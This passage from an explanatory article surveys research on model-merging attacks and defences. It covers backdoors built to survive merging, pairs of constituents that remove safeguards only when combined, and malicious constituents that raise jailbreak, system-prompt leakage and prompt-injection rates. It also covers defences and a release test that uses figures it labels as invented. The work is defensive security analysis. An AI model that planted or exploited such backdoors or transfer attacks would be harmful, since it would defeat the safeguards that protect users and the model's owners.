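The other constituents don't have to be clean for merging to weaken a backdoor. When Arora and colleagues averaged all five backdoored models, the triggers worked 26% of the time on average, down from 95%. Each backdoor had its own trigger, so the other four models diluted it. Averaging also weakened a backdoor that made a chat-style model produce a fixed piece of text, with one clean model cutting the success rate from 98.5% to 2%.

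But the dilution depends on how the owner merges the models and how the attacker trained the backdoored one. When the researchers trained the backdoored model for nine passes over its data and the clean one for three, the trigger still worked on the merged model 67.3% of the time. The clean classifiers were trained for the same task as the backdoored one, so they pushed the merged model towards the right label. A merge of an Italian model and a finance model may lack this correction, because neither was trained on the other's task.

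With task arithmetic, adding constituents may not weaken the backdoor at all. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) points out that owners often set the coefficient to 0.3 however many models they merge. The backdoor then keeps 30% of its strength whether there are three constituents or ten, although the other task vectors may still interfere with it.

### Backdoors designed to survive merging

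Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested backdoors in image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP-type models. Existing backdoors worked well on a single fine-tuned model but succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging. The researchers attributed this to small merging coefficients, so they designed a backdoor to work whether its coefficient was small or large. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the attacker had to supply only one constituent.

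An attack in these tests succeeds when the merged model gives the label the attacker chose. Gangwal and Sharma's targeted attacks built on the base model almost never did this on merged classifiers. Someone who supplies a constituent model can therefore have a kind of control that the base-only attacker in their experiments lacked.

The backdoor can also affect a task that comes from someone else's constituent. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker supplies a classifier of everyday objects, and the owner merges it with a traffic-sign classifier. When a speed-limit sign carries the trigger, the merged model classifies it as a stop sign. The attacker has to guess that the merge will include a task with a "stop sign" label, but doesn't need to know which other models the owner will use.

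*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with language models. The attacker has the base model's weights and some public datasets, can publish one file, and doesn't know the other constituents, the merging method or the coefficients. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary backdoor worked every time before merging and never afterwards. The paper's backdoor worked 91.8% to 100% of the time after merging, depending on the merging method and the task.

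An attacker could make the backdoor stronger, which raises $b$ in the inequality above. Yuan and colleagues tested an earlier attack of this kind, LoBAM. At its higher setting, the backdoor survived every merge, but the published model scored 0% on its intended task, so any owner who tried it would have rejected it. Their own attack avoided this problem. With task arithmetic, the merged model was 3.4 points less accurate than a clean merge on the attacker's task and at most one point less accurate on the other two tasks.

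*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. It also used Llama-3-8B, but the Merge Hijacking backdoor never worked after merging with any of four methods. An independent test would be useful, because the study compares Merge Hijacking with its own new attack and Jinghuai Zhang, who led it, also led *BadMerging*. The training data also differed. Yuan and colleagues trained each constituent on 500 examples of short classification tasks, while *RogueMerge* used 20,000 examples per constituent, covering broader skills such as mathematics and medicine. More heavily trained constituents may interfere more with a backdoor, although neither paper varies the amount of training alone.

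### One constituent that weakens the whole merge

RogueMerge is designed to survive merges of these broader skills. Besides planting backdoors, it has versions that make the merged model more likely to comply with ordinary jailbreaks, make it reveal its system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its assistant), or make it more prone to prompt injection.

The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over four merging methods. Each entry shows the rate for a clean merge, then the rate for a merge with one malicious constituent. The first column of results covers new prompts like those the attacker trained on, and the second covers other kinds of prompt.

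| Attack | Prompts like the attacker's | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 → 100 | 0 → 99.3 |
| Jailbreak | 2 → 77.3 | 27 → 68.3 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 7.8 → 78 | 8 → 78.9 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 → 48.3 | 34.6 → 47.3 |

The jailbreak tests included a constituent trained for safety, and the malicious one still overcame it. Simple harmful requests worked on the clean merge only 2% of the time, which makes the malicious constituent's effect look greater than it would be in practice. More elaborate jailbreaks written by users already worked on the clean merge 27% of the time, and the malicious constituent made them about two and a half times as successful.

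Giving the harmful constituent a smaller share of the merge still weakens the attack. Jailbreak success was 63.8% with five constituents, down from 88% with fewer, and it fell somewhat as the coefficient decreased from 0.4 to 0.25. The strictest limit on the length of task vectors before merging removed the backdoor completely, but the merged model performed worse on its ordinary tasks than a clean merge.

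An owner who picks constituents by their test scores might well choose the malicious one. On the task it was published for, it did about as well as a clean model trained on the same data, and merges that contained it did slightly better than clean merges. The researchers think this is because the attacker also trains the malicious model to perform well after merging. But the experiments all start after the owner has chosen that model, so they can't show how often an attacker would get one into a merge.

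In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues also consider several companies that agree to pool models trained on their private data. A dishonest partner wouldn't have to compete with thousands of other models on Hugging Face, because the other companies would already have agreed to use its model.

A constituent can also make a merge unsafe without anyone intending it. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) reports that common merging methods pass on a constituent's misalignment (its willingness to comply with harmful requests) along with its skills. The publisher may have weakened the constituent's refusals by accident while trying to make it better at medicine or mathematics. Ma and colleagues' Mistral mathematics model, whose merges kept its weakened refusals, is a mild example.

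Zhe and colleagues' merges kept their refusals of plain harmful requests, but they had no misaligned constituent to spoil them.

### Constituents that are harmful only together

If an attacker supplies several constituents designed to be merged with one another, the owner can't rely on testing each one and rejecting any that comply with harmful requests or obey a trigger. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained sets of models whose backdoors worked no better than random guessing before merging and almost 100% of the time afterwards. They did this with image classifiers, BERT models and larger language models, using 12 datasets in all. Detection methods failed to find the backdoors in the separate models.

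In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues distinguish an ordinary bad constituent, which is harmful by itself, from their own attack, in which the constituents are harmless until somebody combines them. They merged the models by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The backdoor generally kept working under different settings as long as the merged model still worked normally.

Two harmless models can have a harmful average. For example, a network's response to a trigger might be the product of two weights. If one constituent has weights 2 and 0 and the other has 0 and 2, both products are 0 and neither model responds. Their average has weights 1 and 1, whose product is 1, so the merged model responds.

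Two ordinary fine-tuned models that ignore a trigger seem unlikely to produce a merge that responds to it by chance. Zhou and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two ordinary fine-tuned models gives roughly the average of their features. If that also held for triggered inputs, the merge would ignore the trigger too. The models in *From Purity to Peril* must depart from this pattern, which is possible because the attacker trained them together with the merge in mind.

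*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to refusals. Its attack, TrojanMerge, hides a change in each of two models. Each change is meant to do little on its own, but together they are meant to remove the merged model's safeguards without a trigger. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful AdvBench requests that produced a harmful answer, before and after the researchers tampered with the constituents.

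| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First constituent | 3.1 → 26.3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 25.0 → 23.1 |
| Second constituent | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 |
| Merge of the two | 1.9 → 71.9 | 3.1 → 81.0 | 24.0 → 85.4 |

The paper's abstract and introduction overstate how invisible the attack is. The introduction describes a rise in harmful answers from 1.9% of requests to as much as 85.4%, but the first figure is for Llama 2 and the second is for Mistral, where the clean merge already had a rate of 24.0%. The paper also describes the tampered constituents as about as safe as the originals, which is true only of both Mistral models and one Llama 3 model. The other three became much less safe, and an owner who compared them with the originals would probably notice.

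Tampering also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two Mistral models' scores fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. An attacker would have trouble passing these models off as improved versions of the originals, though an owner who tested only their special skill might miss the drop.

The attack also needs favourable merging settings. Where the paper doesn't specify them, the researchers tried different combinations and reported the one that produced the most harmful answers. A supplier can't choose the owner's settings. The attack had little effect with a scaling factor of 0.4 or below, where the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to 20.0% of requests, but the rate rose sharply at around 0.6. Giving one constituent 90% of the weight also reduced the rate on Mistral to 46.9%, because the two changes no longer combined as intended.

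All the TrojanMerge experiments merged two models, both from the attacker. If an owner averaged them with one clean model, the combined change would keep two-thirds of its strength, and with three clean models it would keep 40%. Judging by the scaling results, three clean models might suppress most of the effect, but that would need testing because clean constituents also change the merged model's safeguards.

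### What testing the constituents can reveal

Detection depends more on how the harm appears than on how many files the attacker supplied. If a constituent complies with jailbreaks even without a trigger, an owner can discover this by trying some. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that such tests would expose the basic version of RogueMerge. TrojanMerge's constituents may pass the same tests, but the merged model fails them badly, so an owner should notice the problem by testing the merged model with plain harmful requests.

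A trigger makes detection much harder, both before and after merging. When Zhang, He and colleagues made their jailbreak attack depend on a trigger, both the malicious constituent and the merged model behaved almost exactly like clean models on ordinary test prompts. With the trigger, jailbreaks still succeeded about 66% of the time. BAIT, a tool that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's hidden output, gave the researchers' ordinary backdoor a suspicion score of 0.38, below the 0.85 threshold for reporting a backdoor.

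Inspecting the weights didn't identify the malicious constituent either. The researchers measured the average distance between the direction of each constituent's task vector and those of the others. In the jailbreak experiment, the malicious constituent scored 0.9634 and the clean ones scored between 0.9625 and 0.9798. Task vectors for different skills already point in very different directions, so a malicious one doesn't stand out.

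Merging more models isn't a dependable substitute for testing. Arora and colleagues found that merging dilutes backdoors, but *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) describes an attack that uses merging to make a backdoor more effective.

### Replacing the file or replacing the base

| | Weakness inherited from the base | Harmful behaviour in one constituent | Constituents harmful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
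| What must the attacker control? | Only the input | One constituent, and the input if there is a trigger | Two or more constituents, and the input if there is a trigger |
| Could inspecting the constituents reveal it? | Yes, by attacking them from the base, but there is no planted behaviour to find | Often, if there is no trigger; with a trigger, it may not | Often not; the owner has to test the merge |
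| Does changing the base help? | Often, but some attacks also work on other families | Only if the attacker's file no longer fits the merge | Only if the attacker's files no longer fit the merge |
| Must the owner choose the attacker's file? | No | Yes, though an honest publisher's file can be harmful by accident | Yes, and more than one |

An owner who notices harmful behaviour in a merged model can redo the merge, leaving out one constituent at a time, and see when the behaviour stops. Each new merge needs only arithmetic on the weights. If the harm depends on two constituents, leaving out either should greatly reduce it. A weakness inherited from the base model would remain whichever constituent the owner left out.

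Changing the base is much more work because the owner must then replace every constituent. It may still be worthwhile against a base-only attacker, since Zhe and colleagues' suffixes worked much less well on merges from other families. Against a supplier, it helps no more than rejecting the supplier's file, and the supplier can publish another file for the new base. RogueMerge also worked on models from Alibaba's Qwen and IBM's Granite families.

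Switching to a close relative of the base model may not stop even a malicious constituent built from the original base. Zhang, He and colleagues built malicious constituents from the original Llama-3-8B and merged them with clean constituents fine-tuned from a version of that model that other developers had trained further on astronomy. The backdoor still worked 84.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% when the bases matched. Jailbreaks succeeded 71.5% of the time, slightly more often than the 69.8% with matching bases.

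## Defences and a test before release

Even after rejecting harmful constituents, the owner still has to deal with the weaknesses that every constituent shares with the base. The owner can defend against these when choosing the base, while preparing or merging the constituents, after the merge, or when an input arrives. Zhe and colleagues tested seven defences against their own suffix attack on three families of merged models. The table gives the attack's success rate as a percentage.

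| Defence | Where it acts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8 | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| Perplexity filter | Input | 65.8 | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | Input | 62.3 | 61.0 | 73.7 |
| Safety reminder | Input | 61.6 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Safety-Tuned | One constituent | 63.5 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Intent-FT | One constituent | 55.2 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| Safety-Aware Merging | Merging coefficients | 63.2 | 66.4 | 73.6 |
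| Refusal training on attack examples | Finished merge | 18.4 | 15.6 | 20.7 |

Only the last one made a large difference, and it had the easiest test.

### Cleaning and filtering inputs

An altered photograph depends on many small changes to its pixels, so an image service can try to disrupt them before classifying the picture. Gangwal and Sharma tried four ways of doing this. Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, JPEG compression removes fine detail, and a third defence adds a little random noise. The fourth, a crop ensemble, cuts many crops from the picture, enlarges them and averages the model's predictions for them.

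Rounding, compression and noise made no significant difference to the attack's success. The crop ensemble reduced the attack's success modestly, but the service had to run the model 30 times for each picture, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell significantly. The researchers tested the defences only against NI-FGSM on the Cars dataset, where attacks built on the base had changed more than 80% of every merged model's answers. The defences might do better on tasks where the attack is weaker.

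Rounding achieves little because it leaves the average change to the colour values about the same. Suppose the service keeps eight levels of each colour, spaced about 14% of the full range apart, and the attacker shifts a value by 6%. About 42% of the time, the shift moves the value to the next level, and rounding enlarges the change to 14%. The rest of the time, rounding removes the change. The average change is still 6%, and with about 150,000 values in a picture, an attack that relies on the sum of many small changes loses very little.

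The added noise was a defence against attackers who improve an image by querying the target. They have to compare the target's outputs for slightly different versions of the image, and noise makes those comparisons unreliable. An attacker who works on a downloaded base model makes no such comparisons.

For language models, a perplexity filter rejects prompts that a model finds very improbable. If a prompt has $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, its perplexity is

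$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

Zhe and colleagues rejected any prompt with a perplexity above 150, the level at which the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 150 equally likely ones. The success rates did not change, so the filter blocked none of the prompts that would have worked. Such filters can catch the gibberish that some suffix searches produce, but these suffixes evidently looked enough like ordinary text to pass. A lower threshold would block more of them, but also more legitimate prompts that contain code or unusual names. The study does not report the rate of wrongly blocked prompts at any threshold.

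Of the other two input defences, one puts examples of refused requests before the user's prompt, and the other uses a system prompt to remind the model to answer responsibly. They lowered attack success by 3.5 to 9.2 points, but each figure has a margin of error between 3 and 9 points, so some of the reduction may be due to chance. Both need little extra computation because they only make each prompt longer. They might also make the assistant refuse harmless questions, which Zhe and colleagues didn't measure.

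### Safety training in the constituents

Two of the defences add 1,000 safety examples to the training data of one constituent model before the owner merges it. Safety-Tuned uses harmful requests paired with refusals, while Intent-FT uses examples that identify the intention behind a request. Safety-Tuned lowered attack success by 2 to 6 points and Intent-FT by about 10.

However, an appendix to the paper gives lower rates for Intent-FT on two models, 47.4% instead of 57.9% for Llama-3-8B and 42.4% instead of 67.5% for Qwen-7B. The Llama-2-7B rate is 55.2% in both places. On Qwen-7B, the reduction is either 10 points or 35, depending on which figure is used. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, so it's unclear whether Intent-FT is a weak defence or a fairly useful one.

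Neither defence used much safety training. The constituents' ordinary datasets had 8,000 to 80,000 examples, so the safety examples made up 1% to 11% of the total. The merge then combined the constituent trained on them with one that had no safety examples. An owner who trains every constituent could add safety examples to all of them.

Choudhary and colleagues found that the effects of safety training on a much larger dataset can survive merging. Their Gemma base model refused 28.7% of jailbreaks. Merging in a model trained on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, raised this to between 81% and 85%. But the merged models also refused more harmless prompts, answering between 72.9% and 81.0% of them, compared with 92.9% for the base.

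When the researchers cut the refusal constituent's training data to 9,000 examples, the results depended much more on the merging method. The refusal constituent alone refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. TIES merges refused 69.2%, plain averages refused 58.8%, and a merge made with DARE and TIES refused 29.2%, about the same as the original base. An owner who adds a safety constituent therefore has to check that its effect remains after merging.

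These jailbreaks were a harder test than plain harmful requests, but they came from the same collection as the training examples, and nobody had built them using the target's base model. The results therefore don't show how well the merges would resist a suffix designed to transfer.

### Merging methods that try to preserve refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless skill can weaken its refusals. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs such a model by changing only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have caused this weakening. The method works on the small additions that LoRA fine-tuning makes to each layer's weights.

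SafeMERGE first estimates which directions in weight space have to do with safety. For each layer $i$, it subtracts the weights of the raw pretrained model from those of the chat model, which gives a matrix $V^i$. It then projects the fine-tuning update $\Delta W_f^i$ onto those directions and measures how far the update's own direction differs from the projection:

$$\rho^i=\cos\!\big(\Delta W_f^i,\;C^i\Delta W_f^i\big),\qquad C^i=\frac{V^i V^{i\top}}{\lVert V^i\rVert_F}.$$

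If $\rho^i$ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the layer's update has little to do with the directions in which safety training moved the weights. The method then mixes that update with the corresponding one from a "safe" model, which the researchers trained from the same chat model on examples of refusals:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}}^i=\alpha\,\Delta W_f^i+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s^i.$$

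The other layers stay as they were.

Djuhera and colleagues tested this on four chat models, each fine-tuned once for mathematics and once for medical questions. The average share of harmful answers across the eight fine-tuned models fell from 23.2% to 8.9% on DirectHarm and from 14.3% to 6.9% on HexPhi, two sets of harmful requests. Accuracy on the models' own tasks fell by 0.4 points for the two Llama 2 models and rose slightly for the other six.

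The direction of the update was much more informative than its size. When the researchers chose the layers by distance instead of by cosine, the mathematics version of Llama 3.1 still gave harmful answers to 17.4% of DirectHarm requests, compared with 8.8%, and its mathematics accuracy fell from 78% to 42%.

The method needs little data or computing power if the owner has both the raw and chat versions of the base model. The safe model needs at most 2,500 public examples and works for every task, and the layer-by-layer merge can run on an ordinary processor. An owner combining several skills could repair each constituent model before merging, though the paper doesn't test this.

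The SafeMERGE paper doesn't test transfer attacks either, and there is reason to doubt that the method would stop them. The repaired models refused harmful requests about as well as the original chat models, or slightly better, but a suffix built on the original chat model already gets past refusals of that quality.

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which one constituent supplies the safety training and the others dilute it. The paper merges Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mathematics model and a coding model, treating the raw Llama-3-8B as the base. The method scores each weight's importance for a task by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss and averaging the absolute value of the product over examples. It keeps a constituent's change to a weight only if that weight scores highly in both the base and the constituent. If several constituents'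 changes to the same weight meet this condition, the method leaves the weight at its base value.

The table compares the three-model merges. The first two columns of figures are the percentages of harmful requests that produced harmful answers, and the last two are scores on mathematics and coding tests.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unmerged | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
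| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging produced the safest merge, but Model Stock came close on HarmBench and did slightly better at mathematics and coding. The abstract claims that LED-Merging preserves 95% of the models' usefulness and gives the mathematics score as an example. That score is only 66% of what the mathematics model achieved alone, although most of the loss seems to come from merging in general. The safety gain was much larger on a merge of two Mistral models, where the HarmBench rate was 16.0%, compared with 55.8% for task arithmetic, and the mathematics score was about 10 points lower.

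An owner also has to supply example questions and answers for each skill and search for good settings. As with SafeMERGE, the published tests use collections of harmful requests rather than attacks developed on a base model. Zhe and colleagues' merges already refused almost all plain harmful requests, so an improvement on that measure wouldn't be much evidence of resistance to their suffixes. These merges also include Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is public and would give an attacker a better model to practise on than the raw base.

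Safety-Aware Merging, from Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 paper on misaligned constituents, is the only one of these merging methods that anyone has tested against a transferring suffix. It chooses the coefficients according to how risky each constituent seems, and it lowered the suffix's success by at most 4 points. That isn't surprising, because none of the constituents was misaligned, so there was no risky one to give less weight.

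### Refusal training after the merge

The most effective defence in Zhe and colleagues' tests was training the finished merge to refuse their own attack. They collected 1,000 attack prompts built on surrogate merges, paired each with a refusal, and fine-tuned the target on the pairs for one pass. Attack success fell by roughly three-quarters on all three model families. The figures for Intent-FT conflict, but this defence did at least 21 points better than Intent-FT whichever are right.

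The researchers call this an adaptive defence because it responds to a known attack. An attacker can also adapt, by giving their own surrogates the same refusal training and building the attack on those. Zhe and colleagues didn't rebuild the attack after training the target, or try other attacks on it, such as SCAV or AutoDAN. The defender's training examples also came from the same kind of surrogate as the test suffixes, so the target may have learned to recognise one style of suffix. The attack still succeeded 16% to 21% of the time, which is high for an attack that the model was specifically trained to refuse.

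Some of the improvement might come from the additional training rather than from the refusals. Zhe and colleagues' suffixes worked about half as well on fine-tuned models as on merges, apparently because the researchers had adjusted them to merges. Any further training might therefore make the suffixes fit the merge less well. Fine-tuning another copy of the merge on 1,000 harmless examples would show how much of the improvement comes from training alone.

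The training's effect on usefulness is also unknown, because the researchers didn't measure how the trained merge did on mathematics, coding or harmless questions. Every training example ended in a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse more often in general. An owner could check this by putting the same suffixes after harmless requests. If the model refuses those too, it is reacting to the suffix rather than the harm. Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data might reduce the problem.

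The training takes little compute because it uses far fewer examples than any of the constituents needed. But it applies to only one set of merged weights, so an owner who replaces a constituent or changes a coefficient has to repeat the training and then the test on the new merge.

For image classifiers, the equivalent is adversarial training, which means training a model on altered pictures with their correct labels. Gangwal and Sharma rule it out for merged models because the owner usually doesn't have the constituent models' training data. They suggest changing the merging objective instead, by giving tasks different weights and adding a penalty for vulnerability to transfer, but they haven't tested this. Representation surgery, which also needs no labelled data, slightly reduced the success of attacks built on the base model.

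### Hiding or changing the base

Concealing the base model would force the attacker to guess it. In Gangwal and Sharma's tests, the attack scored about 26 points lower when it was built on a CLIP model with a different architecture instead of the merged models' own base. A bad guess might lower the score by roughly that much.

Guessing the base model isn't very hard, though. Song and Zheng's list of open language models that researchers commonly merge has only eleven model families from five developers. An attacker can build a suffix for each family and try them all, or use a provenance test to narrow the choice. An owner can easily remove a default system prompt that names the model, but can't avoid the Llama licence's naming rule, and shouldn't count on the base staying secret.

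Using a less common base protects mainly against attackers who reuse suffixes built for popular models. An attacker targeting the product can download the unusual base too. The choice also leaves the owner with fewer models to merge, because the constituents must share a base and few people publish fine-tuned versions of an obscure one. An obscure base may also have weaker safety training.

It makes sense to choose a base model by how well merged models built on it resist attack. Attacks developed using only the base model succeeded far more often against merges based on DeepSeek-7B-chat than against those based on Llama-2-13B-chat, although both bases are public. An owner could compare candidate bases this way before collecting any models to merge.

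A base with adversarial training sounds like an obvious choice for an image service. But Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that such models are better surrogates for attackers. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted change to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

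The researchers trained 36 image classifiers this way and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. They built attacks on four small models of each kind and tested the attacks on eight larger models of each kind, using 2,000 pictures. The table gives the larger models' accuracy on the altered pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Target with adversarial training | Ordinary target |
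|---|---|---|
| With adversarial training | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Suppose an owner merges models fine-tuned from a public base that has had adversarial training. The attack resembles the top left cell if the merged model keeps the base's robustness, and the top right cell if fine-tuning or merging destroys it. Both cases are worse for the owner than the 32.9% when the attacker's and owner's models are both ordinary.

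The analogy is loose because Awad and colleagues' targets were trained separately from their surrogates, not fine-tuned or merged from them. The attack could also change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, while the adversarial training had covered changes of only up to 2. Against small changes, a base with adversarial training may still be the better choice. It would probably be less accurate, because the adversarially trained classifiers recognised only 50% to 72% of unaltered pictures.

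The researchers think that adversarial training makes models rely on the parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, whereas ordinary models rely more on textures such as feathers. An attack on features that many models use would transfer to more of them. The researchers compared which pixels mattered to a few models, so their evidence is suggestive at best.

In the bottom left cell, an attack built on an ordinary model did worst against a target with adversarial training. This suggests a more promising defence. An owner with enough training data could start from an ordinary public base and give the constituent models adversarial training privately, so that the attacker has no robust model on which to build the attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether that robustness would survive merging.

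### A release test in six steps

None of these defences is dependable, so an owner needs to measure how exposed a particular merge is. The main comparison in the test below runs the same attacks, built using only the base model, against the base, every constituent model and the merge. The language-model study lacked this control. The test doesn't cover backdoors, which need separate screening.

1. **Choose the inputs.** For a chat model, use harmful requests that the base, the constituents and the merge all refuse when nobody has added an attack. For a classifier, use pictures that the merge and the constituent for that task both label correctly. Decide in advance what counts as a success, and check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.
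2. **Build the attacks.** Build one set on the base alone and another on fine-tuned versions of the base that the owner makes for the purpose, including merges of them. Build a third set on an unrelated model. An attack that seldom works on its own surrogate is too weak to show much when it fails elsewhere.
3. **Run every attack on every model.** Send the same inputs to the base, each constituent and the merge, with the same settings and the same judge. For a classifier, test each constituent on its own task. Compare merged and fine-tuned models using the attacks built on the base alone, because a suffix adjusted to merges will favour merged targets. The attacks built on the base's relatives show what a better-prepared attacker could do.
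4. **Add a random control.** For pictures, change every pixel at random by as much as the attacker may. For prompts, add a suffix of random text as long as the attack's. The control shows how often a model fails when the change carries no information about its base.
5. **Report absolute rates with intervals.** A ratio to the surrogate's rate can hide how many attacks worked. With 500 requests, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. If none of the 500 succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.
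6. **Repeat the test after each change.** A new constituent, merging method or coefficient produces a different model. If the owner has used the results to choose a coefficient, the final check needs new inputs, because the chosen merge may simply have been lucky on the old ones.

The table below uses invented figures for the company that merged Italian, finance and general-purpose versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The figures are percentages of 500 harmful requests, and the last two columns count an attack only if the random suffix had failed on the same request.

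| Model | Random suffix | Attack built on the base | Attack built on the base, random suffix failed | Attack built on an unrelated model, random suffix failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 62 | 60 | 14 |
| Italian | 2 | 39 | 37 | 14 |
| Finance | 2 | 44 | 42 | 17 |
| General-purpose | 2 | 37 | 35 | 14 |
| Merge | 8 | 58 | 50 | 17 |

The attack built on the base succeeds on 58% of requests against the merge and 40% against the average constituent, a difference of 18 points. The random suffix also succeeds 6 points more often on the merge, so 6 of the 18 points are due to general fragility, which anyone could exploit without the base.

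Excluding the requests on which the random suffix worked, the attack succeeds 38% of the time against the average constituent and 50% of the time against the merged model. The 38% is inherited exposure, which the company would have had if it had released one fine-tuned model. Merging added the other 12 points. An attack built on an unrelated model gains only 2 points from merging, so most of the 12 points depend on the attacker having the right base. Fine-tuning had cut the success rate from 60% on the base model to 38%, and merging undid about half of that reduction.

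The company should also compare the merge with its most exposed constituent, the finance model, since it could have released that one instead. The difference is 8 points. Because both models received the same prompts, only the requests on which they differed matter. If $b$ attacks worked only on the merge and $c$ only on the finance model, out of $n$ requests, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

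$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With $b=95$ and $c=55$, this gives 8 points, with an interval from about 3 to 13. The merge is probably more exposed than any of its constituents, but the company can't yet tell whether the difference is trivial or serious.

Suppose the company then raises the merging coefficients, repeats the test with new requests, and the merge's result falls from 50% to 41%. If the constituents still average 38%, merging now adds 3 points of exposure instead of 12. The company has to check that the assistant still works well in Italian and on financial questions, because larger coefficients can increase interference. Changing the coefficients is unlikely to remove much of the inherited 38%. To reduce that, the company would have to try refusal training on the finished merge or start again from a different base.
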